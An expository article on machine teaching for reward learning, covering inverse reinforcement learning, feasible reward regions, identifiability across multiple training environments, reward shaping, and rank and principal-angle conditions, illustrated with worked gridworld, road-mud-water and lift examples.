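# Machine teaching for robust reward learning: choosing training environments and feedback that generalise to unseen tasks

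## Reward functions, environments and teachers

Machine teaching for reward learning studies how to choose examples and other feedback so that a machine can work out what a person wants from as little data as possible. Reward learning methods infer a reward function, a rule for scoring what happens, from human behaviour and judgements. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows what the learner should learn selects the training data. Early research combining the two dealt with one navigation task at a time. More recently, researchers have looked for reward functions that work across several environments, including some not used in training.

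*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service robot that has to do the same job in different physical layouts, with different limits on its movements. A reward inferred in one building may fit all the feedback given there and still produce wrong behaviour in the next, because nothing in the first building tested the relevant choice.

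### A small navigation problem

An environment consists of states, actions, dynamics and a discount factor. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. An environment and a reward function together form a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of discounted rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

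Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example small enough to check by hand. A robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell is the exit, where the task ends. The top middle cell is grey and the other five are white. From the top right cell, the robot can reach the exit either straight through the grey cell or along the bottom row.

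The reward is linear in the features. It equals w · features, where w is a list of reward weights. The two features here are "white" and "grey", with weights w₀ and w₁. Brown and Niekum point out that linearity is not much of a restriction, since a feature can itself be a complicated function of the state. But someone has to list the features that matter, because a learner cannot put weight on a feature that isn't on the list.

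Feature counts are the discounted sums of the features along a route. With γ = 0.9, the short route enters white cells at steps 0 and 2, which gives a white count of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, and the grey cell at step 1, which gives a grey count of 0.9. Multiplying the counts by the weights gives the return. Suppose that the true weights, written w*, are −1 for white and −4 for grey:

| Route from the top right cell | White count | Grey count | Return under w* |
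|---|---|---|---|
| Through the grey cell | 1.81 | 0.90 | −5.41 |
| Around, by the bottom row | 4.10 | 0 | −4.10 |

The robot should go around. A learner that has instead inferred weights of −1 and −2 scores the short route −3.61 and the long one −4.10, so it goes through the grey cell and gets 1.31 less true return than it would have by going around. The true return lost by acting on the learned reward is called the regret. A learner with weights of −1 and −3 also has the wrong weights but takes the right route, so its regret is zero. When there are several environments, Larian and colleagues average the regret over them.

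### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal or nearly so, whereas reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives driving as a case where IRL helps, because an expert can demonstrate driving but it is hard to write down exactly how a driver trades off different goals.

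Behaviour underdetermines the reward, because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since it makes every policy optimal.

The reason to infer a reward instead of copying the expert's policy is that the environment may change. A policy specifies what to do in each state, so some of its instructions become wrong when a wall moves. A machine that has learned the reward knows what is worth reaching or avoiding, so it can plan again. If the machine will only work where the demonstrations took place, copying the policy may do just as well. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

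Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this in simulation in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing, and a copied policy kept heading for the blocked path. In another, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The copied policy scored −58.8 with the damaged body. A new policy trained on the inferred reward scored 130.3 by turning to face forwards and crawling on the hind legs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the inferred reward still worked with the damaged body but led to a much lower score.

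The learned reward also carried over only when Fu and colleagues restricted it to depend on the state alone. When it could depend on the action as well, it encouraged the old path through the maze, because it reflected the training environment's dynamics as well as the expert's goal. An inferred reward can therefore fail in the same way as a copied policy. Instead of restricting the reward, a teacher can change the evidence the learner gets.

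### From one choice to a region of possible rewards

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, set out how a learner can use a single observed choice. If an expert takes action a in state s, then a must be at least as good as any alternative b. "Good" here means return, and return is weights times feature counts, so for every b:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

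where μ(s, a) stands for the expected feature counts from taking action a in state s and following the expert's policy from then on.

In the grid, an expert who starts in the top right cell goes down. Subtracting the feature counts of the short route from those of the long one gives 2.285 for white and −0.9 for grey. The constraint is 2.285 · w₀ − 0.9 · w₁ ≥ 0, and dividing by 0.9 turns this into Brown and Niekum's version:

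2.539 · w₀ ≥ w₁

Their other constraint is w₀ ≤ 0. If white cells had a positive reward, the robot would stay on the grid to collect it instead of leaving. When white cells have a negative reward, the first inequality means that the penalty for a grey cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. Brown and Niekum show that all the other comparisons between actions follow from these two constraints, which therefore contain everything the optimal policy for this grid implies about the weights.

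With two features, each pair of weights is a point on a plane, and each constraint keeps the points on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a hyperplane and the side that remains is a half-space. The overlap of all the half-spaces is the feasible reward region, the set of all weights consistent with the feedback so far.

The region is a cone, a wedge with its tip at zero, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision. If (−1, −4) is in the region, then (−10, −40) is too, and watching the expert cannot distinguish them. This is harmless, since both sets of weights lead to the same behaviour everywhere. But the cone is unbounded, so using its volume to measure uncertainty requires bounding the weights first. Cakmak and Lopes use a hypercube, and Larian and colleagues use a ball of radius 1.

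Demonstrations differ in how much of the plane of weights they rule out. Suppose the expert starts in the bottom middle cell and goes left and then up, when up and then left would have been just as short. The learner can conclude only that w₀ ≥ w₁ about grey, i.e. that grey is no better than white. Weights of −1 and −1 are still feasible, and a learner that settled on them would walk straight through the grey cell from the top right. The expert and the reward are the same in both cases, and only the starting cell differs.

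Larian and colleagues show that comparisons, corrections and emergency stops also give linear inequalities on the weights, because each identifies a preferred trajectory and a rejected one. This assumes that the person giving the feedback makes no mistakes.

### The machine teaching problem

The general form of the problem comes from Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. The teacher looks for the training set D that solves:

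minimise TeachingCost(D)
subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

Here θ̂ is the model the learner learns from D, the risk measures how unsatisfactory that model is to the teacher, and ε is the tolerance. In Brown and Niekum's version for IRL, D is a set of demonstrations, the cost is the number of demonstrations and the risk is the regret. Their learner only has to behave almost as well as the teacher, or exactly as well when ε is zero. It does not have to recover w* itself, which would be hopeless because infinitely many rewards explain any policy.

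The solution depends on how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a learner that fits a line through the origin but shrinks its estimate of the slope towards zero. A teacher who wants a slope of 1, and believes the shrinkage has strength 1, can teach it with the single point x = 1, y = 2. If the strength is really 2, the same point produces a slope of 2/3. Brown and Niekum similarly assume that the learner treats every demonstrated action as an error-free inequality of the kind above.

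Machine teaching and active learning both aim to reduce the data a learner needs, but in active learning the learner chooses the questions without knowing the target, whereas in machine teaching a teacher who knows the target chooses the examples. Zhu and colleagues compare the two on the task of finding a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers below the threshold have one label and numbers above it have another. To get within 0.001 of the threshold, a learner that receives random labelled numbers needs about 1000 of them. An active learner needs around 10, because it can halve the remaining interval with each question. A teacher needs only two examples for any tolerance, one just below the threshold and one just above.

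### Why not just hand over the reward?

There is an obvious objection to all this. A teacher who knows w* could send the learner the weights and skip the demonstrations.

People often know what they want but cannot write it down. Zhu and colleagues discuss a person who can pick out highly representative examples of the information to extract from web documents but cannot formulate a model to extract it. Abbeel and Ng's driver is in a similar position. This is a good reason for people to choose their examples carefully, but a weaker defence of the teaching algorithms, which take w* as an input and so cannot run for someone who cannot supply it. Larian and colleagues ask how a human can best teach an agent, but they too assume an expert teacher who knows w*. Their results are best read as showing what a fully informed teacher could achieve.

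Brown and Niekum give several other reasons, among them gauging how hard a task is to teach and defending against malicious demonstrations. The one they develop furthest is that optimal teaching gives a lower bound for active learning. A teacher who knows the answers could volunteer any information a learner would get by asking questions, so no active method can learn from less data than the best teacher needs. Researchers can then see how far an existing method is from this limit. Computing the bound requires w*, which the researchers know because they made up the test problems themselves. The bound is approximate in practice, since Brown and Niekum's algorithm finds a small teaching set but not necessarily the smallest.

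Solutions to teaching problems can also help people teach better, and there is some direct evidence for this. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people online to teach a simulated robot to navigate. The participants knew the goal (for example, that dark grey ground used ten times more battery) and chose where demonstrations should start, while the software filled in the optimal path. Half of them also received general advice based on the teaching algorithm, which was to show all types of terrain and to start where the alternatives are also good options. Without the advice 5 of 40 people taught optimally, and with it 17 of 40 did. The learner's remaining uncertainty was lower on average with the advice in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, and each task had just ten people with the advice and ten without.

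*Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) also found that guidance improved people's teaching in three classification problems. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) trained novices to teach a robot a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. Guidance from machine teaching improved the robot's learning by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills the novices had not practised teaching. The 70% improvement shows that the novices' teaching generalised to other skills, not that a learned reward works in a new environment.

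### What the teacher has to choose

Brown and Niekum's teacher works in one given environment and only selects demonstrations. The figure of 2.539 in their grid comes from the length of the detour, and no demonstration in that grid can show whether the penalty for a grey cell is three or thirty times that for a white one. A grid with a longer detour could narrow the range of possible ratios.

Larian and colleagues therefore let the teacher choose the environments as well as the feedback to give in each. Their teacher knows the dynamics of every training environment but knows nothing about the held-out environments later used to test the learned reward. It minimises the number of environments first and the number of pieces of feedback second, so using one fewer environment justifies any amount of extra feedback.

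## What a single environment cannot reveal

A learner that has watched an expert in only one environment is still uncertain about the reward. Some of that uncertainty doesn't affect behaviour in any environment, but the rest can cause mistakes in a new one and could be removed by choosing better training environments. Amin and Singh (2016) drew this distinction in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which studies a learner that can watch the same agent in several environments.

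### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, gives an equivalent reward function. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and differ from them only in their units. Amin and Singh prove that there are no other equivalences for rewards that depend on the state alone. They call uncertainty between equivalent reward functions representational unidentifiability and argue that a learner can ignore it.

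A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no sequence of environments can rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore require a learner to find the right reward only when the true one is not constant.

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent keeps collecting it forever. In a task that ends at an exit, like the one in Brown and Niekum's grid, a constant bonus can keep the agent from leaving.

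Amin and Singh's other category is experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards are not equivalent but the observed behaviour is optimal under both. They illustrate it with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a cell marked x. Cell x might be the only rewarding cell, or a second cell, y, might carry a smaller reward and lie on a shortest path to x, so that the agent collects it on the way. The same policy is optimal in both cases, so watching the agent for longer in this maze does not help. With the walls moved, the agent's route through a second maze shows that y is rewarding. A third maze shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, so the learner can begin to compare the rewards at x and y.

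Amin and Singh also measured the problem in simulation, on 10-by-10 grids where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They gave a standard IRL algorithm the agent's complete policy in a single maze. Across 100 random mazes and a range of settings for the algorithm, even the best combination left an error of more than 5 in the worst cell. More demonstrations in the same maze would not have reduced the error, because the algorithm already had the whole policy. Uncertainty that no feedback from the same environment can remove is called structural ambiguity.

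### Road, mud and water

Structural ambiguity can arise in two ways, and a small example shows the difference. A robot crosses cells of road, mud and water, with true weights of −1, −3 and −10 per cell. Without discounting, the return of a route is the sum of its cells' weights.

Environment A offers three routes: 4 cells of road, 5 cells of road or 2 cells of mud. Their true returns are −4, −5 and −6. Suppose the teacher correctly compares every pair of routes for the learner. The learner infers that road has a negative weight, because 4 cells of it are better than 5. It also infers that the penalty for mud is at least 2.5 times the penalty for road, because 5 cells of road are better than 2 of mud. The remaining comparison, 4 cells of road against 2 of mud, follows from these two.

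The robot then moves to one of two new environments. In B it must choose between 4 cells of road and 1 of water, and in C between 8 cells of road and 3 of mud. Under the true weights it should take the road in both.

| Weights for road, mud, water | Returns of the three routes in A | Choice in B | Choice in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, −10 (true) | −4, −5, −6 | Road | Road |
| −1, −3, +5 | −4, −5, −6 | Water, regret 6 | Road |
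| −1, −2.6, −10 | −4, −5, −5.2 | Road | Mud, regret 1 |

All three sets of weights put the routes in A in the same order, so all three fit every comparison the teacher could make there.

The mistake in B happens because no route in A crosses water. The feedback from A is therefore consistent with any weight for water, and a learner that settles on a weight above −4 will walk into water in B.

The mistake in C occurs because the comparisons in A show only that mud is at least 2.5 times as bad as road, while the choice in C depends on whether it is more than 8/3 (about 2.67) times as bad. Repeating the comparisons in A would not narrow this range, since the same three routes always come out in the same order.

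The regret caused by loose inequalities depends on the new environment, so a regret of 1 does not show that they are the lesser problem. The feedback from A puts no upper limit on the penalty for mud. Weights of −1, −100 and −10 also fit it, and a robot with those weights would cross 90 cells of road to avoid one cell of mud, for a regret of 87.

The remedies also differ. To learn about water, the robot needs an environment where some route crosses water. To narrow down the penalty for mud, it needs routes that trade road for mud at close to the true rate of three to one. Adding a pond to A would not narrow down the mud penalty if the road and mud routes stayed the same.

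### The single-environment theorem

Larian and colleagues prove a general result about untested directions for two environments with the same features and the same true weights w*. For each environment, they take the differences in feature counts between all pairs of possible trajectories. The span of these differences is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding them. If the second environment has a feature difference outside the span of the first, then some wrong set of weights satisfies every constraint available in the first environment but violates at least one in the second.

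The proof constructs the wrong weights. With A as the first environment and B as the second, and with vectors listing road, mud and water in that order, it goes as follows:

1. The feature differences in A include (−1, 0, 0), which is 4 road minus 5 road, and (5, −2, 0), which is 5 road minus 2 mud. Their span contains every vector with a zero for water.
2. The feature difference in B is (4, 0, −1), which lies outside that span. Removing the part that lies inside leaves (0, 0, −1). This vector is orthogonal to every feature difference in A, meaning that its product with each of them is zero. So is its opposite, u = (0, 0, 1).
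3. Adding any multiple of u to w* therefore leaves every comparison in A exactly as it was. The new weights, w* + εu, satisfy all the constraints from A for any value of ε.
4. In B, the true weights favour road by w* · (4, 0, −1) = 6. Each unit of u reduces this margin by 1, so the preference reverses once ε is greater than 6. Setting ε = 15 gives −1, −3 and +5, the weights that led the robot into the water.

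The result covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and shows that a bad reward fits all the feedback. Whether a learner would pick that reward, and how much regret would follow, depends on the learning algorithm and on the new environment.

The theorem does not cover loose inequalities. The feature difference in C is (8, −3, 0), which lies in the span of A because its water component is zero. The theorem's condition fails for A and C, but the feedback from A does not rule out a mistake in C.

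Straight after the theorem, Larian and colleagues compare two gridworlds with white and grey cells that differ in layout and exit position. Every reward that fits the optimal demonstrations in the first grid also fits those in the second, but not the other way round. Teaching in the first grid is therefore enough for both, while teaching only in the second can leave the robot with a reward that fails in the first.

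The example has only two features, though. If the robot can step on both colours before it reaches the exit, it can linger on white in one trajectory and on grey in another. The feature differences then span the whole plane of weights, so the second grid has no untested direction. Its feasible region is larger because its inequalities are looser. The example illustrates environment-dependent ambiguity well, but of a kind that the theorem does not cover.

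The same applies to most of a larger set of examples in the appendix, where Larian and colleagues sampled 200 grids of two rows and three columns, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five, with the exit in a random position. The exceptions are grids where the exit is the only cell of its colour. Every route there crosses a single colour before the exit, so all the feature differences lie along one line and one direction goes untested. Larian and colleagues also drew the feasible region for each grid. Some layouts narrowed the weights to a thin wedge. Others left a much larger region, typically those with more grey cells, where the optimal routes have more similar features.

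The 200 grids are good evidence that layout matters a lot. They are weaker evidence about structural ambiguity, because Larian and colleagues computed the regions from optimal demonstrations alone, and other feedback in the same grid might shrink some of those regions. For example, a demonstration in environment A shows only that 4 cells of road are better than either alternative, which makes mud at least twice as bad as road. Raising that lower bound to 2.5 requires a comparison between the two worse routes.

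Larian and colleagues list among their contributions a formal account of how identifiability depends on the environment. They do not cite Amin and Singh's paper, which made the general point ten years earlier, or *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which worked out exactly what one environment leaves undetermined for a different kind of expert. Neither older paper deals with a teacher who combines several types of feedback.

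### Experts who sometimes choose worse actions

The examples so far assume a perfect expert, whose choices show which option is better but not by how much. An entropy-regularised expert gives away more. This expert maximises the expected return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which is the entropy of the action probabilities multiplied by a coefficient λ. Better actions then come up more often, but every action comes up sometimes:

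π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action and following the expert's policy afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s, including the bonuses. The expert's action frequencies reveal the differences in value between actions. For example, if λ is 1 and the expert takes one of two available actions 73% of the time, that action's value is about 1 higher than the other's.

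Cao and colleagues suppose that the learner knows all these probabilities exactly, along with λ, the dynamics and the discount factor. The reward still remains open. Their first theorem states that one can pick any function v that assigns a number to each state, and the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

will make the observed policy optimal, with v as its value function. T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. For each choice of v there is exactly one such reward.

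Q combines the immediate reward for an action with the value of the state it leads to. An expert may favour a door because going through it is rewarding or because of what lies behind it, and the expert's action probabilities are the same in both cases.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so each state supplies only 4 independent observations, 80 in total. That leaves 20 numbers free, one for each state, which are the values of v.

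However, a single environment can be enough to identify the reward up to an added constant if the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state. When two actions from the same state lead to different states, the learner can infer how much more valuable one of those states is than the other from how likely the expert is to choose each action, because the actions carry no reward. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if a single state has actions leading to each of them, and they join these links into chains. For deterministic dynamics, they prove that the expert's policy identifies the reward if and only if these chains connect all the states.

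A chessboard shows how this can fail. Suppose a robot must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. It always alternates between white and black squares, so no state has actions leading to both colours. Adding an amount c to the reward of every white square and subtracting c/γ from that of every black one doesn't affect any decision. If the robot can also bump into the edge and stay where it is, some white squares have one action that leads to white and another that leads to black. This links all the squares and removes the ambiguity.

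This result helps explain the experiments by Fu, Luo and Levine, where the inferred reward carried over to a changed maze only when it depended on the state alone. But this restriction helps only if the true reward also depends on the state alone. A state-only reward may not capture the preferences of someone who cares how a robot does a job as well as where it ends up.

### Reward shaping and changes in the dynamics

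The free values in Cao and colleagues' formula are closely related to reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a machine learn faster. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified potential-based shaping as the kind of extra reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and with discounting the two terms cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, which no action can change.

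This kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from positive scaling, no other change to the reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment.

Setting Φ = −v turns the shaping term into v(s) − γv(s′), which matches the last two terms in Cao and colleagues' formula except that the formula averages over next states. This averaging is why the free values matter even though shaping is harmless under any dynamics.

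Suppose γ is 0.9 and, in some state, the left button takes the robot to room A and the right button takes it to room B. Room A has a potential of 10 and everything else has zero. Shaping adds 9 to the robot's reward when it enters room A and subtracts 10 when it leaves one step later. Discounted back to the moment of choosing, the 10 becomes 9, so the two cancel.

Now an engineer swaps the buttons. If the learner stored the bonus as a reward for entering room A, the bonus and the charge still cancel. If it stored the bonus as a reward for pressing left, pressing left earns 9 and leads to room B, where there is no charge, while pressing right earns no bonus and leads to a charge worth 9. The learned reward now favours the left button by 18 more than it should. The potentials can be any size, so the error has no upper limit.

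A new discount factor can cause errors even when the learner stores the bonus in the right place. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a direct route and a detour through an extra state. If the extra state has a potential of 10, the bonus of 9 for entering it and the charge of 10 for leaving it one step later cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, the discounted charge is only 5, so the detour looks better by 4 than it is.

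Rewards that depend on the next state introduce a further ambiguity, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Reward can be moved between the possible outcomes of an action while the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a robot that tries to go right ends up to the right, to the upper right or to the lower right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each outcome, and another might give −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they cannot be told apart from a policy for the slippery grid. On dry ground, where the robot always moves as intended, the second reward penalises going right.

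Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics differ between two environments, the expected rewards in the new one can take any values and still be consistent with the expert's policy in the old one. Skalse and Abate add that even if the dynamics differ only slightly, and in a single state, two reward functions that fit the expert's policy can disagree as strongly as any two reward functions can.

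These statements concern what a learner can guarantee, and they assume a reward with a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, S′-redistribution is impossible. Skalse and colleagues expect rewards that are linear in a set of features to be less ambiguous too. For example, a learner with one weight each for road, mud and water cannot shift reward from one patch of road to another. Larian and colleagues use linear rewards over states and actions, so S′-redistribution does not arise in their setting.

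The table shows which changes to a reward remain harmless when one aspect of the environment changes and the rest stays the same.

| Change to the reward | New dynamics | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | Harmless | Harmless |
| Shaping, stored by state and next state | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| Shaping, averaged into a reward for each state and action | Can change the best policy | Can change the best policy |
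| Moving reward between possible next states | Can change the best policy | Harmless |

The learner can infer even the scale of the reward from an entropy-regularised expert whose λ is known, because larger rewards would make the expert choose the best action more often. New starting states also cause no problem if the learner has seen the full policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that two rewards with the same optimal policies in an environment still share them when only the starting state changes.

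Collecting a different type of feedback in the same environment may not help much. Skalse and colleagues compared how ambiguous the reward would remain even with unlimited demonstrations or trajectory comparisons, and found that most data sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

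## When several environments determine the reward

A learner gets a feasible reward region from each environment in which it watches an expert. If the expert makes no mistakes, the true reward lies in all of these regions, so the learner can keep only their overlap.

In the example with road, mud and water, environment A showed only that the penalty for mud is at least 2.5 times the penalty for road. An expert in environment C, who takes 8 cells of road over 3 of mud, raises that lower bound to 2.67. Suppose another environment, D, offers 10 cells of road or 3 of mud. The true returns are −10 and −9, so the expert crosses the mud, and the penalty for mud can be at most 3.33 times that for road. Together, the two choices confine the ratio to between 2.67 and 3.33, whereas the choice in D alone would also fit harmless mud and the choice in C alone would fit mud a thousand times as bad as road.

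More environments of this kind would narrow the range further. The number needed and how much they must differ depend on what the experimenter can change and how much the expert's behaviour reveals.

### An experimenter who can set any dynamics

Amin and Singh describe an algorithm for an experimenter who can set any dynamics. They assume that the expert is perfect, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the experimenter sees what the expert would do in every state. The algorithm needs only two actions.

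Its first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the expert either stay in the current state or move to the other state in the pair. The expert's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward, whatever the discount factor. A single environment can test all the pairs at once, and each round halves the number of candidates.

Suppose an experimenter does not know that four states have rewards of 2, 12, 5 and 9. The first environment pairs state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4, and the expert prefers states 2 and 4. The second environment pairs the two preferred states with each other, and the two rejected states with each other. The expert prefers state 2 to state 4 and state 3 to state 1, so state 2 has the highest reward and state 1 the lowest.

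The second stage places the other states on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). On this scale state 3 is at 0.3 and state 4 at 0.7. The best and worst states become dead ends where the expert stays for good. In every other state, one action means staying put and the other is a gamble, which leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The expert gambles if p is higher than the current state's position on the scale. The experimenter then tries the midpoint of the range that remains:

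| Environment | p in state 3 | Choice | Range for state 3 | p in state 4 | Choice | Range for state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | Gamble | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | Stay | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.375 | Gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | Stay | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.3125 | Gamble | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.6875 | Stay | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

After six environments, the midpoints of the two ranges are within 0.02 of the true positions. Reducing the error to at most 0.001 would take 11 environments with four states, and only 19 with 1,024 states. In general, the number of environments needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of d/ε, written O(log(d/ε)), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed.

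Because the experimenter sets the odds of each gamble, even a perfect expert's choices show how far apart the rewards are on this scale.

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that a learner could influence an environment so freely. Their algorithm needs an expert who can jump from any state to any other, while someone who builds mazes can only move the walls. But given the right environments, the algorithm can recover a reward from behaviour alone, to any precision, up to scale and an added constant.

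### Two environments with an entropy-regularised expert

Far fewer environments may be enough if the expert is entropy-regularised. In the earlier example with two buttons, the left one led to room A and the right one to room B, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose pressing left gives 2 more reward than pressing right, and the task ends one step later with a reward of 10 in room A or 0 in room B. Pressing left is then better by 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The learner can infer this difference from the expert's action frequencies, but not how much of it comes from the button and how much from the room.

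If an engineer swaps the buttons, the left one becomes worse by 7, because 2 − 9 = −7. The average of 11 and −7 is 2, which is the value of the button itself, and the remaining 9 comes from the room. The learner could also keep the buttons where they are and watch a second expert with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. For that expert, the left button is better by 2 + 5 = 7. The drop from 11 to 7 is 4, which must be 0.4 times the reward in room A, so that reward is 10.

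Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their formula for a single environment gives the reward in terms of the expert's policy and a free number v(s) for each state. Two environments with the same reward give two such formulas, which must agree. They call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. Each side of the equation is a change to the reward that has no effect on the expert's policy in one of the environments, so a solution where neither function is constant is a change that goes unnoticed in both.

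If the pair is value-distinguishing, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant, and possibly none does. In a single environment, any policy that gives every action positive probability is consistent with some reward, so we need the second environment to find out that the two experts do not share a reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition in a form that a computer can check. For each action a, they write down the block

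( I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ )

where I is the identity matrix and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. They stack the blocks for all the actions into one matrix, which has two columns for every state. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of its columns that are independent of one another, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. One column is always redundant because of the added constant.

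Environments with randomly generated dynamics easily meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 random cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-cell grid also met the condition, although they differed only in how often the agent slipped (noise levels of 0.2 and 0.4).

### A pair of environments that fails

A lift with broken buttons gives a simple pair that fails the test. There are two states, the ground floor and the top floor, and two buttons. In the first building the lift goes to the ground floor with probability 0.75, whichever button the robot presses. In the second building the probability is 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rows of the matrix are:

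| Row | First building, ground | First building, top | Second building, ground | Second building, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either button, from the ground floor | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 | −0.675 |
| Either button, from the top floor | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |

The two buttons produce the same rows, so the rank is only 2, but the condition requires 3. A robot that likes the top floor and one that hates it would press the buttons equally often in both buildings.

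Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the part of the reward that depends only on exogenous state, meaning state whose next value depends only on its current value. For example, a robot that cannot affect the weather makes the same decisions with or without an extra reward on rainy days, so its decisions don't show whether it receives that reward.

This matters only if the robot later gets some control over the exogenous variable. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when a reward learned in two environments gives an optimal policy in a particular third one. This is guaranteed exactly when the learner would learn nothing more about the reward by watching an expert in the third environment. They again express this as a condition on ranks.

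They checked this in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies exogenously. The matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed for identification. But the learned reward still gave the right policy in a third environment, where the random shocks to productivity had a spread of 0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 in the first two. On a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind was exogenous, the reward learned from four experts also worked for other wind patterns, and watching more experts brought no further improvement.

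Restricting the form of the reward also helps. When Rolland and colleagues expressed the firm's reward as a weighted sum of three known features, they identified the weights exactly from two environments. This restricted setting is closer to that of Larian and colleagues.

### Measuring how different two environments are

The rank condition is all-or-nothing, and a pair of environments can satisfy it while being almost useless. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example equivalent to slightly repairing the broken lift. In the second building, pressing the first button on the ground floor now raises the robot's probability of staying there by a small amount β. Any β above zero raises the rank to 3, so exact knowledge of the two policies would identify the reward.

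The true reward in the example is 1 on the top floor and 0 on the ground floor. When β is small, the experts' behaviour is also almost optimal for the opposite reward, −1 on the top floor. In practice a learner estimates the policies from a limited number of demonstrations, so it could easily infer the opposite reward. In a third environment, where the robot's actions have more influence, acting on that reward lowers the return (including the entropy bonus) by about 4.81.

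Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles. In each environment, the reward changes that don't alter the expert's policy form a subspace. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward leaves the expert's policy unchanged in both environments. The second measures how close the two subspaces come to sharing another direction, and it is zero exactly when the rank condition fails.

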